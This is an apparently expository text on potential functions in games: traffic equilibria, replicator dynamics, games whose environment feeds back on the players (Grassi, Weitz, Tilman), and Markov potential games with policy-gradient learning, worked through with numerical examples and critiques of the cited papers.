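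If the travel times are the slopes of Beckmann's function, the inequality is the condition for a minimum, meaning that the function does not fall in any direction the drivers can take. The inequality also makes sense when no such function exists. For a given number of drivers, a solution exists whenever travel times are continuous. It is unique if, for any two different flows f and g, the sum over roads of (tr(f) − tr(g))·(fr − gr) is positive. For the main and side roads, with flows that differ by u and v, this sum is u² + uv + v², which is positive unless u and v are both zero. So the solution can be unique without symmetry, as long as cross-effects are weak enough compared with each road's effect on itself.

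The planner no longer has a single quantity to minimise, but Dafermos proposed a method that supplies one at each step. The method fixes the delay each road receives from traffic on other roads at its present level, so that each road's travel time depends only on its own flow. It then minimises the Beckmann function of this simplified network, updates the fixed delays and repeats. Starting with both roads empty, the first minimum puts six drivers on the main road and all ten on the side road. After the update, the side road has a fixed delay of 6 minutes, and the next minimum puts four drivers on it, which is the equilibrium. If cross-effects are too strong, the method may not converge.

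### The replicator dynamic

In the replicator dynamic of evolutionary biology, the share xi of strategy i changes at the rate

xi·(Fi − F̄),

where Fi is its payoff and F̄ is the population's average payoff. Strategies that do better than average grow, in proportion to how common they already are.

Suppose the game has a potential f whose slopes are the payoffs Fi. Under the replicator dynamic, the share xi of people playing strategy i changes at the rate xi·(Fi − F̄), where F̄ is the average payoff. The potential therefore changes at the rate Σ Fi·xi·(Fi − F̄), which equals Σ xi·(Fi − F̄)², the variance of payoffs in the population. So f rises until every strategy in use has the same payoff. In the game with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, when half the people play each strategy, strategy 1 has a payoff of 2 and strategy 2 has a payoff of 2.5. Both are 0.25 from the average, so the potential rises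 at the rate 0.0625 as people move towards strategy 2.

The replicator dynamic climbs f along the steepest path under a metric due to the mathematician Siavash Shahshahani, in which a small step v has squared length Σ vi²/xi. Under this metric, the gradient of f is the direction v for which Σ vi·wi/xi equals Σ Fi·wi for every step w that the population can take. Setting vi = xi·(Fi − F̄) turns the left side into Σ Fi·wi − F̄·Σ wi. The last term is zero because the shares always add up to 1, so the entries of w add up to zero. The replicator dynamic is therefore the gradient of f. The metric gives more length to a change in a strategy's share when the strategy is rare. Raising a share from 1 percent to 2 percent counts for about as much as raising one from 50 percent to 57 percent, so the steepest path changes the shares of rare strategies slowly.

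Hofbauer and Sigmund used this result in population genetics, where the strategies are variants of a gene and the payoff aij is the fitness of an individual that carries variants i and j. If fitness does not depend on which parent each variant came from, aij = aji and the three-way condition holds automatically. The potential is then half the average fitness, so natural selection raises average fitness in this model. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the replicator dynamic circles the state where all shares are one third, repeatedly returning to its starting point from any other mixture of all three strategies.

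### Wider definitions

*Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) gives a definition that covers most of these cases. In it, g(x, y) is the payoff to an individual who chooses x when the population does y. A function is a potential if, as the population's behaviour moves in a straight line from any choice y to any other choice x, the function changes at the rate g(x, z) − g(y, z) at every point z on the way. This rate is the gain to an individual from choosing x instead of y when the population is at z. The strategies can be anything that allows mixtures, and the function need not be defined for populations of a different size.

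Under this definition, when people change strategy a few at a time, their gains add up, on average, to the difference in potential between the population's starting and final states. The order in which people move does not affect this total, just as it did not in games with a few agents. Cheung and Lahkar (2018), in *Nonatomic potential games*, study games in which members of a large population choose from a continuous range, such as firms choosing output, and show that these games are limits of potential games with finitely many agents.

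In a mean-field game, each member of a very large crowd plans a path over time, and its costs depend on how the crowd is distributed along the way. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, who developed the theory in the 2000s, identified a case in which these games have a potential function. If the cost of being at each place is the slope of a single function of the crowd's distribution, the members' separate plans satisfy the optimality conditions of one planning problem for the whole crowd.

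The three-way test shows which crowds have a common potential. Let K(x, y) be the discomfort a pedestrian in a corridor feels at x when another is at y. If K depends only on the distance between them, it is symmetric and the test holds. The test fails if pedestrians mind only the people ahead of them, each of whom adds a discomfort of 1. For three positions x, y and z, in order along the corridor and within sight of each other, K(x, y) + K(y, z) + K(z, x) is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while K(x, z) + K(z, y) + K(y, x) is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. People who react only to what is in front of them therefore have no common potential, even if they all have the same preferences.

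## Incentives that depend on an environment with memory

A fishing boat's profit depends on how many boats are out today and on how many fish earlier catches have left in the sea. Each agent's incentives in such a setting depend on both the agents' present choices and an environmental state S, such as a fish stock, a reputation or the condition of a road. The agents considered here respond only to their current incentives and ignore how their choices will change S later.

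Whether a potential still exists depends on how S changes. S may change for reasons unrelated to the agents, as the weather does. It may depend directly on their current actions, as the noise in a crowded room does. Or it may accumulate the effects of their past actions, as a fish stock does.

### An environment that changes from outside

Take case A of the linear example, with a1 = a2 = a, and let a be 1 in winter and 2 in summer. In each season the game has the exact potential

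P = a·(x1 + x2) − x1²/2 − x2²/2 + x1·x2/2,

with its peak at (2, 2) in winter and (4, 4) in summer. Suppose that the agents reach the peak every season. When summer comes they climb from (2, 2) to (4, 4), which raises P from 6 to 8, so the movers' gains add up to 2. When winter returns they climb back from (4, 4) to (2, 2), which raises P from 0 to 2, for another 2. After a year the agents are back at the same profile in the same season, with total gains of 4.

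Within a season, every loop sum is zero. A loop that takes a year need not sum to zero, because the weather changes P even when no agent moves. The start of summer adds 4 to P at (2, 2), and the start of winter subtracts 8 from P at (4, 4).

The same accounting limits how long agents can keep improving. Their total gains equal the overall change in P minus the changes in P that come from outside. If P stays within a range of width R, and the sizes of the outside changes add up to at most V, the gains cannot exceed R + V. Agents who move only for a gain of at least δ therefore make at most (R + V)/δ moves. If V grows more slowly than time, the share of time they spend moving keeps shrinking.

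In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this kind for agents who adjust by gradient descent, based on how much the potential changes between rounds. They also point out that equilibria can jump when payoffs change only a little, so the movement of the equilibrium can overstate how much a game has changed. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) extends the argument to agents with common interests whose costs vary over time and who share a state that both their actions and outside disturbances change. That setting has no fixed equilibrium, so the paper bounds the agents' distance from the current one.

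### An environment that follows present behaviour

If S is a function σ(x) of the present profile, we can substitute it into the incentives, which then depend on the profile alone. The ordinary symmetry test applies again, but we have to recompute the cross-effects, because agent j now affects agent i's incentive both directly and through S. If each agent takes S as given, as a driver does with traffic, the condition for a potential is

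∂gi/∂xj + (∂gi/∂S)·(∂σ/∂xj) = ∂gj/∂xi + (∂gj/∂S)·(∂σ/∂xi).

Suppose agents affect each other only through S. Each unit of agent i's action adds ki to S, and each unit of S adds ri to agent i's incentive. Each unit of agent j's action then adds ri·kj to agent i's incentive. An exact potential exists if the ratio of ri to ki is the same for all agents, and a weighted potential exists if the ratios all have the same sign.

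For example, two people in a room both add to the noise. One talks louder when the noise rises, and the other talks more quietly. At any fixed noise level, neither person affects the other's incentive, so the cross-effects are zero and the test seems to succeed. Once we include how each voice changes the noise, the cross-effects are 1 and −1, as in case B, so no potential exists.

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, study a large population whose environment depends only on the share x of people who cooperate at that moment. People meet in random pairs. If everyone cooperates, the environment is intact and the payoffs are, for example, those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If nobody cooperates, the environment is ruined and the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, so a cooperator gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector,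 while a defector gets 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. When only some people cooperate, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two cases.

The advantage of cooperating is then (1 − 2x)·(1 + x), which is positive when fewer than half cooperate and negative when more than half do. Under the replicator dynamic, the population settles at one half. With other payoffs, the outcome can depend on the starting share of cooperators. If a cooperator in an intact environment gets 3 and 1 and a defector gets 2 and 0, the population moves to full cooperation from any start above one half and to no cooperation from any start below it. The population cannot cycle in any of these cases, because a population with two strategies always has a potential.

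### An environment that accumulates the past

Suppose now that S carries over from one period to the next. Grassi's *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (March 2026) has a minimal model with two agents who choose numbers x1 and x2. The environment stores their past disagreements:

next S = (1 − γ)·S + β·(x1 − x2).

Each unit of disagreement adds a constant β to S, and a fraction γ of S fades each period. Agent 1's incentive is −2βS and agent 2's is +2βS. Each agent changes its number by its incentive times the step size η. If agent 1 has been above agent 2 for some time, S is positive, which pushes agent 1 down and agent 2 up.

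With β = 1/2, γ = 1/2 and η = 1/4, the incentives are −S and +S. Starting from x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and S = 0, the model runs as follows.

| Period | (x1, x2) | S | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.5 | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | (0.375, −0.375) | 1.5 | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 1.125 | (−1.125, 1.125) |

In period 4 the agents agree exactly, but S still pushes them past each other. They then turn back and approach agreement in smaller and smaller swings.

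Grassi claims that incentives that depend on such a memory are "generically" non-conservative, meaning that no fixed function of the agents' choices has them as its slopes, except in special cases that a small change to the model would destroy. If such a function existed, the incentives would have symmetric cross-effects. But the incentives depend on S, which depends on the path the agents have taken, so the incentives at a given profile vary with history. Grassi concludes that symmetry fails except where the asymmetries caused by memory happen to cancel. Grassi grants in the proof sketch that the incentives may have a potential while S is held fixed, but still states in the paper's conclusion that the cross-effects differ when incentives depend on S.

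In Grassi's own example, both cross-effects are zero for any fixed S, because agent 1's incentive, −2βS, does not contain x2 and agent 2's does not contain x1. With S fixed, the incentives therefore have the potential −2βS·(x1 − x2).

The conclusion is still right, for a simpler reason. In the table, the profile (1, −1) has the incentives (0, 0) in period 0 and (−1, 1) in period 1. The incentives therefore depend on more than x, and a function of x cannot match both because it has only one set of slopes at each point. This argument does not rely on cross-effects and has no exceptions for special cases. It applies whenever the same profile occurs with two values of S that give different incentives, even if there is only one agent, such as one whose appetite for lunch depends on what it ate for breakfast.

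It is therefore a weaker result than a failure of symmetry. The game with two seasons also has no potential in x alone, but it has one in each season. Grassi's model has one in each period too, but there the agents' own past behaviour changes the potential. The noisy room has no potential at all, even though its incentives depend only on present behaviour.

### How much the lag matters

Grassi shows that the agents' disagreement, d = x1 − x2, dies out if and only if 4ηβ² is below γ. This agrees with the model's equations, which multiply the pair (S, d) each period by a matrix with determinant 1 − γ + 4ηβ². When the agents swing back and forth, the square of the swings' size is multiplied by this determinant each period, so the swings shrink exactly when it is below 1. (A determinant printed in Grassi's text has 2ηβ² in place of 4ηβ², which does not fit the model.) The two incentives always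 cancel, so x1 + x2 never changes, and agents who converge meet at the average of their starting positions.

Grassi suggests that slow recovery from shocks, with rising variance and autocorrelation, could warn that coordination is about to break down. In the model, however, recovery is also slow when β is small, because the memory then hardly pushes the agents together. With γ = 1/2 and η = 1/4, the threshold is β ≈ 0.71. In the long run, a disturbance is multiplied each period by about 0.98 at β = 0.1, 0.75 at β = 0.25, 0.87 at β = 0.5 and 0.995 at β = 0.7. An observer therefore cannot tell from slow recovery alone whether the coupling is weak or close to the threshold.

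The remaining calculations for this model are not in Grassi's paper. If S adjusts instantly, or the agents move so slowly that S always has time to settle, then S stays at β(x1 − x2)/γ, where the amount that fades equals the amount added. The incentives become −(2β²/γ)(x1 − x2) for agent 1 and the opposite for agent 2. These are the slopes of −(β²/γ)(x1 − x2)², so there is again an exact potential. The agents' steps are η times their incentives, so they follow the slopes of −(ηβ²/γ)(x1 − x2)². Memory rules out a potential only to the extent that S lags behind the agents' behaviour.

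The instability comes from dividing time into periods. When periods are long, the agents go on responding to an old value of S after their own movement should have changed it. If each period lasts a time h, and β, γ and η are rates per unit of time, the condition for stability is 4ηβ²h < γ. For any positive β, γ and η, this holds once h is small enough, so the model never loses stability in continuous time. In that case, the quantity 4ηS² + (x1 − x2)² changes at the rate −8ηγS², so it never rises. It is a Lyapunov function and behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

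### Potentials on the joint space

Even if no function of the profile alone is a potential, one might exist on the joint space of profiles and environmental states. We can test for one by treating S as the strategy of an extra agent whose incentive is the rate at which S changes, which is β(x1 − x2) − γS in continuous time.

In Grassi's model, raising x1 adds β to this rate, while raising S adds −2β to agent 1's incentive. These effects have opposite signs, so the joint space has no weighted potential. There is also no weighted potential with any other environment that counteracts what changed it, such as a thermostat.

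If the eigenvalues are real, the motion can still be a gradient under some other measure of distance (see the section on weaker potentials). In the continuous-time version of Grassi's model, the eigenvalues are real when 16ηβ² is below γ², because the memory then fades fast enough for the agents to approach each other without oscillating. When 16ηβ² is above γ², the agents spiral, and no such measure exists around the resting point.

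An environment that reinforces behaviour gives a different answer. Let S be the installed base of a product, meaning the stock of equipment and skills that its users have built up. Two agents choose how much to use the product. Agent i's incentive is ai − xi + mS, and S changes at the rate k(x1 + x2) − γS, with m and k positive. More use builds a larger base, and a larger base attracts more use. The function

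P = a1·x1 − x1²/2 + a2·x2 − x2²/2 + m·S·(x1 + x2) − (mγ/2k)·S²

has the agents' incentives as its slopes in x1 and x2, and its slope in S is m/k times the rate at which S changes. It is a weighted potential, and it rises whenever the agents or the base move. The agents cannot cycle, but they can get locked in. If use must lie between 0 and 1, with a1 = a2 = −1, m = 2 and k = γ = 1, nobody using the product with S = 0 is a resting point, and so is everyone using it fully with S = 2.

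J. R. Marden defined a potential for games that move in steps, and *A Strategic Learning Algorithm for State-based Games* (2018) restates the definition. The potential is a function φ of the agents' actions and the state, and it must meet two conditions. When any one agent changes its action at a fixed state, φ must change by exactly that agent's gain. When the state changes while the actions stay the same, φ must never fall. A pair of actions and state that maximises φ is then an equilibrium in the sense that no agent gains by deviating in any state that keeps recurring under those actions.

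The installed base meets both conditions as long as it never overshoots its resting level. Grassi's model fails the condition on the state. At a fixed S, any candidate φ must equal −2βS(x1 − x2) plus some function of S alone. When disagreement is large and S is rising, the first term falls at a rate proportional to the disagreement. The function of S would have to make up for this loss, but it cannot depend on the size of the disagreement.

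### Cooperation that depletes and restores its environment

Biologists have studied the same kind of feedback in large populations. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, use the payoffs that Chen, Zhang and Li later adopted, but their environment has a memory. Its quality n lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

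n(1 − n)·(θx − (1 − x)),

where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperators improve the environment θ times as fast as defectors degrade it. The advantage of cooperating is now (1 − 2n)·(1 + x), so people turn to cooperation when the environment is poor and to defection when it is good.

With n in place of x in one factor, the outcome changes completely. The population no longer settles at one half. It cooperates, the environment recovers, people start to defect, the environment declines, and people start to cooperate again. Weitz and colleagues proved that every path, apart from the resting point, is a closed loop. If θ = 2, and behaviour and environment change at the same speed, the quantity

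n(1 − n)·x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²

keeps its initial value for ever. The paths circle its peak at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2. Nothing can rise steadily along a closed loop, so this process has neither a potential nor a strict Lyapunov function on the joint space, although it has a potential at every fixed n.

Closed loops depend on the symmetry of these payoffs. The general case depends on four incentives, which *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes as incentives to lead or follow a change.

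| Environment | Everyone else cooperates | Everyone else defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rich: gain from defecting | Leading a gold rush | Following a gold rush |
| Poor: gain from cooperating | Following an environmental movement | Leading an environmental movement |

When all four are positive, Weitz and colleagues' condition for growing oscillations is that the product of the two gains from following exceeds the product of the two gains from leading. Their three examples fall on different sides of it:

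| Gains from leading (rush, movement) | Gains from following (rush, movement) | Product for leading | Product for following | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | Closed loops |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | Growing oscillations |
| 3, 0.95 | 1, 1.5 | 2.85 | 1.5 | Settles at a mixture |

When people gain a lot from doing what others do, they switch late and all together, so the environment swings further each time. If the oscillations grow, the population passes closer and closer to four extreme states (everyone cooperating or defecting, in a full or an exhausted environment) and stays longer near each one before moving to the next. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. If a lone cooperator does not gain even in an exhausted environment, the environment does not recover and everyone ends up defecting.

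The speed of the environment does not affect which of these outcomes occurs. This is peculiar to Weitz and colleagues' environment, which does not regrow or decay by itself. If behaviour stays constant, the environment drifts all the way to one extreme or the other. Tilman and colleagues studied environments that do regrow or decay by themselves, such as a fish stock or a pollutant. For a pollutant, n moves towards the present share x of people who pollute little, at the rate εα(x − n), where α is the pollutant's rate of decay and ε is the speed of the environment relative to that of behaviour.

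In these environments, when all four incentives are positive, lasting cycles occur only if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead and ε is below a critical value. In one of Tilman and colleagues' examples, the gains from leading the rush and the movement are 2 and 1, and the gains from following them are 1 and 3. With α = 1, the equations give a resting point where n and x are both about 0.58, which is unstable only if ε is below about 0.065.

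A fast environment keeps n close to x, so the system reduces to the one-variable case of Chen, Zhang and Li, which has a potential. When the environment is slow, the gains from following others can carry people past the equilibrium before the environment responds. Grassi's model has no such gains, because an agent's incentive does not depend on what the other agent is doing now, so it stays stable in continuous time however slowly its memory fades.

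The same reasoning applies to fishing. Tilman and colleagues show that the simplest model never produces an endless cycle in which boats overfish, cut back when the stock collapses and return when it recovers. A boat's profit in this model depends only on the stock and its own effort, so it gains as much from leading a change as from following it. The two products are therefore equal, and high- and low-effort boats end up in a stable mixture. A market price that falls as the total catch rises does not create cycles either, because it affects all boats alike. Cycles become possible if a way of fishing grows more efficient as more boats use it, since this rewards boats that follow a change.

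Tilman and colleagues expect cycles to be more likely between grasses and legumes. Legumes enrich the soil with nitrogen, but they do better in poor soil, while grasses do better in rich soil. Either plant usually spreads more easily when it is already common than when it is newly invading, which gives both a gain from following. Legumes also release nitrogen slowly, so the environment responds slowly.

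Other changes to the model also alter the outcome. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) replaces the replicator dynamic with other imitation rules, and its simulations produce cycles of a fixed size that attract paths from both inside and outside. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2024) lets resources differ from place to place. The oscillation disappears when people's strategies affect the rate of resource change strongly enough, and clusters that form on a grid make the system even more stable.

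Real populations are finite, so chance also affects how they change. In ordinary evolutionary games, the size of these random fluctuations depends on the size of the population. In games with environmental feedback, it depends instead on the environment's carrying capacity, according to *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025). *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) also gives the agents themselves memory, so they adapt their behaviour to their previous interactions.

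### The environment as an opponent

*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that formalizes the approach of treating S as an extra agent. The theorem concerns populations that follow the replicator dynamic while their payoffs change in response. A broad class of such systems is equivalent to a larger game with fixed payoffs, in which each environment is a player.

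In the main example, species compete as in rock-paper-scissors, and species i also gains μ·wi from the share wi of its own resource. A resource's share shrinks when its species is more common than average. The environment therefore acts like a player who receives −yi for choosing resource i, where yi is the share of species i. If we multiply the environment's payoffs by μ, they cancel what the species gain from the resources. The payoffs from the contest among the species also sum to zero, so the rescaled system is a zero-sum game.

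Skoulakis and colleagues prove that in every such game with an equilibrium that uses all strategies, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. A weighted measure of the distance from equilibrium stays constant, whereas a potential would rise. A close return can take a long time. In a simulation with 64 players, where each player's strategies set the colour of one pixel in a picture, a rough copy of the original picture appeared within several hundred iterations, but a clearer copy took more than 100,000.

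If each resource grew with use, as a footpath does, and the species gained only from their resources, the signs would agree. The sum of wi·yi over all species would then be a weighted potential, and the species and their resources would both change in ways that increase it.

Players' strategies can have predictable averages even if they never settle. When the equilibrium is unique, each player's time-average strategy converges to its equilibrium strategy, and its time-average payoff to its equilibrium payoff. Skoulakis and colleagues compute these equilibrium strategies and payoffs by solving a single linear optimisation problem, even though the players are not all climbing a common function.

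## Agents who plan ahead in a changing state

The agents in the last section responded to their current incentives and ignored how their choices would change the environment. An agent who plans ahead may leave fish in the sea today to catch more next year. Such an agent chooses a rule for how to act in every situation. The agents' incentives in choosing rules may follow a potential function even when their incentives in choosing actions do not, and the reverse can also happen.

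### Markov games and their potentials

In a Markov game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the world is in one of several states in each period. The agents observe the state and choose actions, and each receives a payoff that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The state and the actions also determine the probability of each possible next state.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability with which an agent chooses each action. The value of a profile of policies to agent i is the expected sum

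Vi = ri(0) + γ·ri(1) + γ²·ri(2) + …,

where ri(t) is the agent's payoff in period t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) calls a game with a changing state a Markov potential game if, for each starting state, there is a function Φ of the agents' policies that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023) also defines a weaker property, which requires such a function for only one given starting state.

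This is the definition of an exact potential, with policies as strategies and values as payoffs. The loop test therefore applies, and each agent's value is Φ plus a term that its own policy cannot affect.

A Markov potential game always has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Policies that maximise Φ form an equilibrium. If one of the agents randomises, fixing the others' policies leaves it with a single-agent planning problem, which always has an optimal policy without randomness. Switching to that policy leaves the agent's value unchanged, so Φ stays at its maximum, and the same step can be repeated for each remaining agent that randomises.

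### Steering the state

A Markov game can lack a potential even if the game in each state has one. In an example by Leonardos and colleagues, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives 0 in state 0, and the payoffs are reversed in state 1. Actions do not affect current payoffs, so any constant function is a potential for each state. But the state changes if the agents choose different actions and stays the same otherwise.

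Let γ = 1/2, and suppose that both agents choose action 0 in state 1, so that the game never leaves state 1 once it gets there. If their actions match in state 0, the game stays there forever, and the values are 4 for A and 0 for B. If their actions differ, both values are 2. A therefore gains 2 by making the actions match, and B gains 2 by making them differ. This is matching pennies again, with a loop sum of 8.

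The game has no deterministic equilibrium, whatever the agents do in state 1. If their actions match in state 0, B gains by changing its action and reaching state 1. If they differ, A gains by matching B's action and staying in state 0.

Agents who both want to stay in the same state can also lack a potential. In another of the paper's examples, A and B play this game, a version of the battle of the sexes, in which both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes:

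| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0 | 5, 2 (φ = 4) | −1, −2 (φ = 0) |
| A chooses 1 | −5, −4 (φ = −6) | 1, 4 (φ = 2) |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and φ is an exact potential for a single round. If both choose 0, they play again in the next period. After any other outcome the game ends, and both receive 0 from then on.

Let p and q be the probabilities with which A and B choose 0. They play again with probability pq, so agent i's value equals its expected payoff plus γpq times the same value. Solving for the value gives

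Vi = (φ + ui)/(1 − γpq),

where φ is now the expected potential and ui is the part of agent i's expected payoff that only the other agent affects. For A, this part is 2q − 1. In a single round it would cancel out of every comparison that A makes. Here it is divided by 1 − γpq, which contains p, because A's policy affects how long the game lasts.

With γ = 1/2, the values are 10 and 4 when both always choose 0, and the other three outcomes keep the values in the table. From there, A switches to 1 and loses 15, B switches to 1 and gains 8, A switches back and loses 2, and B switches back and gains 6. These changes sum to −3 rather than 0, so no exact potential exists.

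Leonardos and colleagues show that φ is still an ordinal potential. A's value and φ both rise with p exactly when q is above 1/6. This agreement depends on A's payoffs. When q = 1/6, A expects 0 from either action, which is also what it gets after the game ends. If all of A's payoffs in the table were 1 higher, φ would still be a potential for a single round. But at q = 1/6, A would then prefer action 0, because playing again would be worth more than 0, while φ would not change with p, so φ would no longer be an ordinal potential for the whole game.

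Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state in which the game played has no potential. Suppose that two agents play matching pennies, and that in the next period each receives what the other received, multiplied by 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1/2, the winner gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow, which cancel after discounting. The agents then play a game with a potential, and after each round of it they return to matching pennies with a fixed probability. Matching pennies and the payoffs that follow it add nothing to either agent's value, whatever the agents do, so the whole game has a potential. Brock, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks*, note that all known examples of this kind are toy examples.

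### Conditions that guarantee a potential

If the game in every state has a potential, agent i's payoff in each period is a term φ, shared by all agents, plus a term ui that its current action cannot affect. Its value is the discounted sum of these payoffs. The discounted sum of the φ terms is a potential for the whole game if no agent can change the discounted sum of its own ui terms by changing its policy.

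One way to ensure this is to require that actions do not affect the next state. The earlier game with two seasons is an example, since no agent can affect when the season changes. Brock and colleagues object that this condition rules out any state that agents can control.

Leonardos and colleagues also give a wider condition. For each state, the expected discounted sum of agent i's ui terms must have the same slope with respect to the probability of every action agent i can take there. Raising one probability means lowering others by the same total, so a change in agent i's policy then leaves the sum unchanged. Games in which all agents receive the same payoff meet the condition because their ui terms are zero, and the agents' shared value is the potential. Brock and colleagues say the condition is hard to check in other cases.

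It is not enough for the ui terms to be the same in every state. Suppose two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma twice and add up their payoffs, and the state records their first-round moves. Both rounds have the same payoffs and potential. A tit-for-tat policy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's first move.

| Step, starting with both on tit-for-tat | Mover's total before | Mover's total after | Gain |
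|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 changes to always cooperating | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 changes to always defecting | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Agent 1 returns to tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 returns to tit-for-tat | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The loop sum is 5, so the game has no exact potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because the loop contains gains but no losses. In a single round, agent 2 cannot affect the part of its payoff that depends on agent 1's move, but over two rounds it can, because tit-for-tat copies agent 2's previous move.

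In 2021, David Mguni and co-authors proposed a condition called state transitivity. It requires that a change of state, with all actions held fixed, change every agent's payoff by the same amount (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026, *Markov Population Potential Game*). Brock and colleagues call it "quite restrictive", and their own model does not satisfy it. The twice-played prisoner's dilemma does, because its payoffs do not depend on the state. State transitivity and a potential in each state are therefore not enough together to guarantee a potential when agents can respond to the state.

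### States that belong to one agent

The charge in a household's battery is a state that only the household controls. Several papers use such private states to guarantee that a potential function exists, without assuming that agents can't affect any state. In the simplest version, each agent has its own state, which no other agent affects, and its policy depends only on that state.

Brock and colleagues needed something more general for a model of households with batteries, heat pumps and electric cars. The wholesale price of electricity belongs to no household, and the same weather affects them all. They prove that a game with a potential in every state is a Markov potential game if the state divides, for each agent, into a local part and a remainder that meet three conditions:

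- The agent's actions and local state do not affect how the remainder changes.
- The agent's ui term does not depend on its local state.
- The other agents' policies do not respond to its local state.

The potential is then the discounted sum of the φ terms. In the model, φ is the households' total benefit minus the cost of supply and an extra penalty on each household's own load, much like the penalty on large firms in the Cournot potential. In simulations of a network with 18 nodes, the equilibrium was almost as good for society as the best possible policies.

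The condition on the other agents' policies is essential. In the twice-played prisoner's dilemma, let each agent's local state be a record of whether it cooperated in the first round. The other agent cannot change this record, and the payoffs do not depend on it. But tit-for-tat breaks the condition because it responds to the other agent's record, and when such policies are allowed, the game has no potential function.

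Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, state that private states and a potential in each period are enough to give the whole game a potential, even when policies may depend on everyone's states. The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. But their learning method is for agents who see only their own observations, so no agent can respond to another's record.

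Sometimes agents' private states do not affect their equilibrium choices. In *Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response* (2025), users buy electricity at a price that depends on total demand and the supply of renewable power, and can store it for later. Each unit they consume is worth the same to them, so their equilibrium purchases do not depend on how full their batteries are. The paper therefore uses a smaller game whose only state is the renewable supply, which users cannot affect. This smaller game is a Markov potential game, and solving it gives an equilibrium of the original game in polynomial time. No one knows a polynomial-time method for finding equilibria in Markov games in general.

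### Plans fixed in advance

Economists and control engineers distinguish open-loop plans, which fix an agent's action at every date in advance, from feedback plans, which respond to the state as it changes. A policy in a Markov game is a feedback plan. The same distinction applies in differential games, which have a changing state in continuous time.

Whether a potential exists can depend on the kinds of plans the agents may use. If the agents in the twice-played prisoner's dilemma must commit to both moves at the start, they cannot play tit-for-tat. Their total payoffs then have an exact potential, which is the sum of the potentials of the two rounds.

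For an economic example, suppose Cournot firms build up capacity over time, and each firm produces at capacity and pays a cost that depends only on its own investment. With open-loop plans, the discounted sum of the Cournot potentials, minus all investment costs, is an exact potential. With feedback plans, a firm may invest more to make its rivals invest less. Its capacity then affects its rivals' output, which changes the part of its profit that depends only on their output, so the sum is no longer a potential.

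Open-loop plans, in which agents commit to their actions in advance, do not always help. In the game where A and B prefer opposite states, the agents still play matching pennies under such plans.

*Dynamic Potential Games in Communications* (2015) formulates dynamic potential games as a set of linked control problems, one for each agent, in which agents may share parts of the state. *Stochastic Potential Games* (2020) notes that earlier work on these games used open-loop plans, and extends the theory to random transitions and feedback plans.

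### Learning a policy independently

In policy gradient learning, each agent repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities in small steps that raise its own value. All agents update at once, and each needs information only about its own payoffs, its own actions and the state. In a Markov potential game, the gradient of an agent's value with respect to its own probabilities equals the gradient of Φ with respect to those same probabilities. The agents' updates therefore combine into one step up the gradient of Φ.

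Leonardos and colleagues prove that, after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², the agents reach a profile where nobody can gain more than ε by changing their own policy. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of steps.

The proof relies on steps small enough that the slopes of Φ hardly change during a step, so the agents cannot overshoot like the two people in the corridor. Each step then raises Φ by at least a constant times the square of the step's length. The total rise in Φ is limited, so at least one of the first T steps must be shorter than a constant times 1/√T. When a step is that short, no agent has a direction in which its value rises steeply.

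When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's value has a property called gradient domination, which means that its gain from any change of policy, however large, is at most a constant times the steepest slope available to it. The largest possible gain is therefore also of order 1/√T. Without this property, a small slope would not rule out a much better policy far away.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the first T profiles is close to an equilibrium, but that profile may not be the last one or the one with the highest Φ. The number of steps also includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is ten billion when γ = 0.99.

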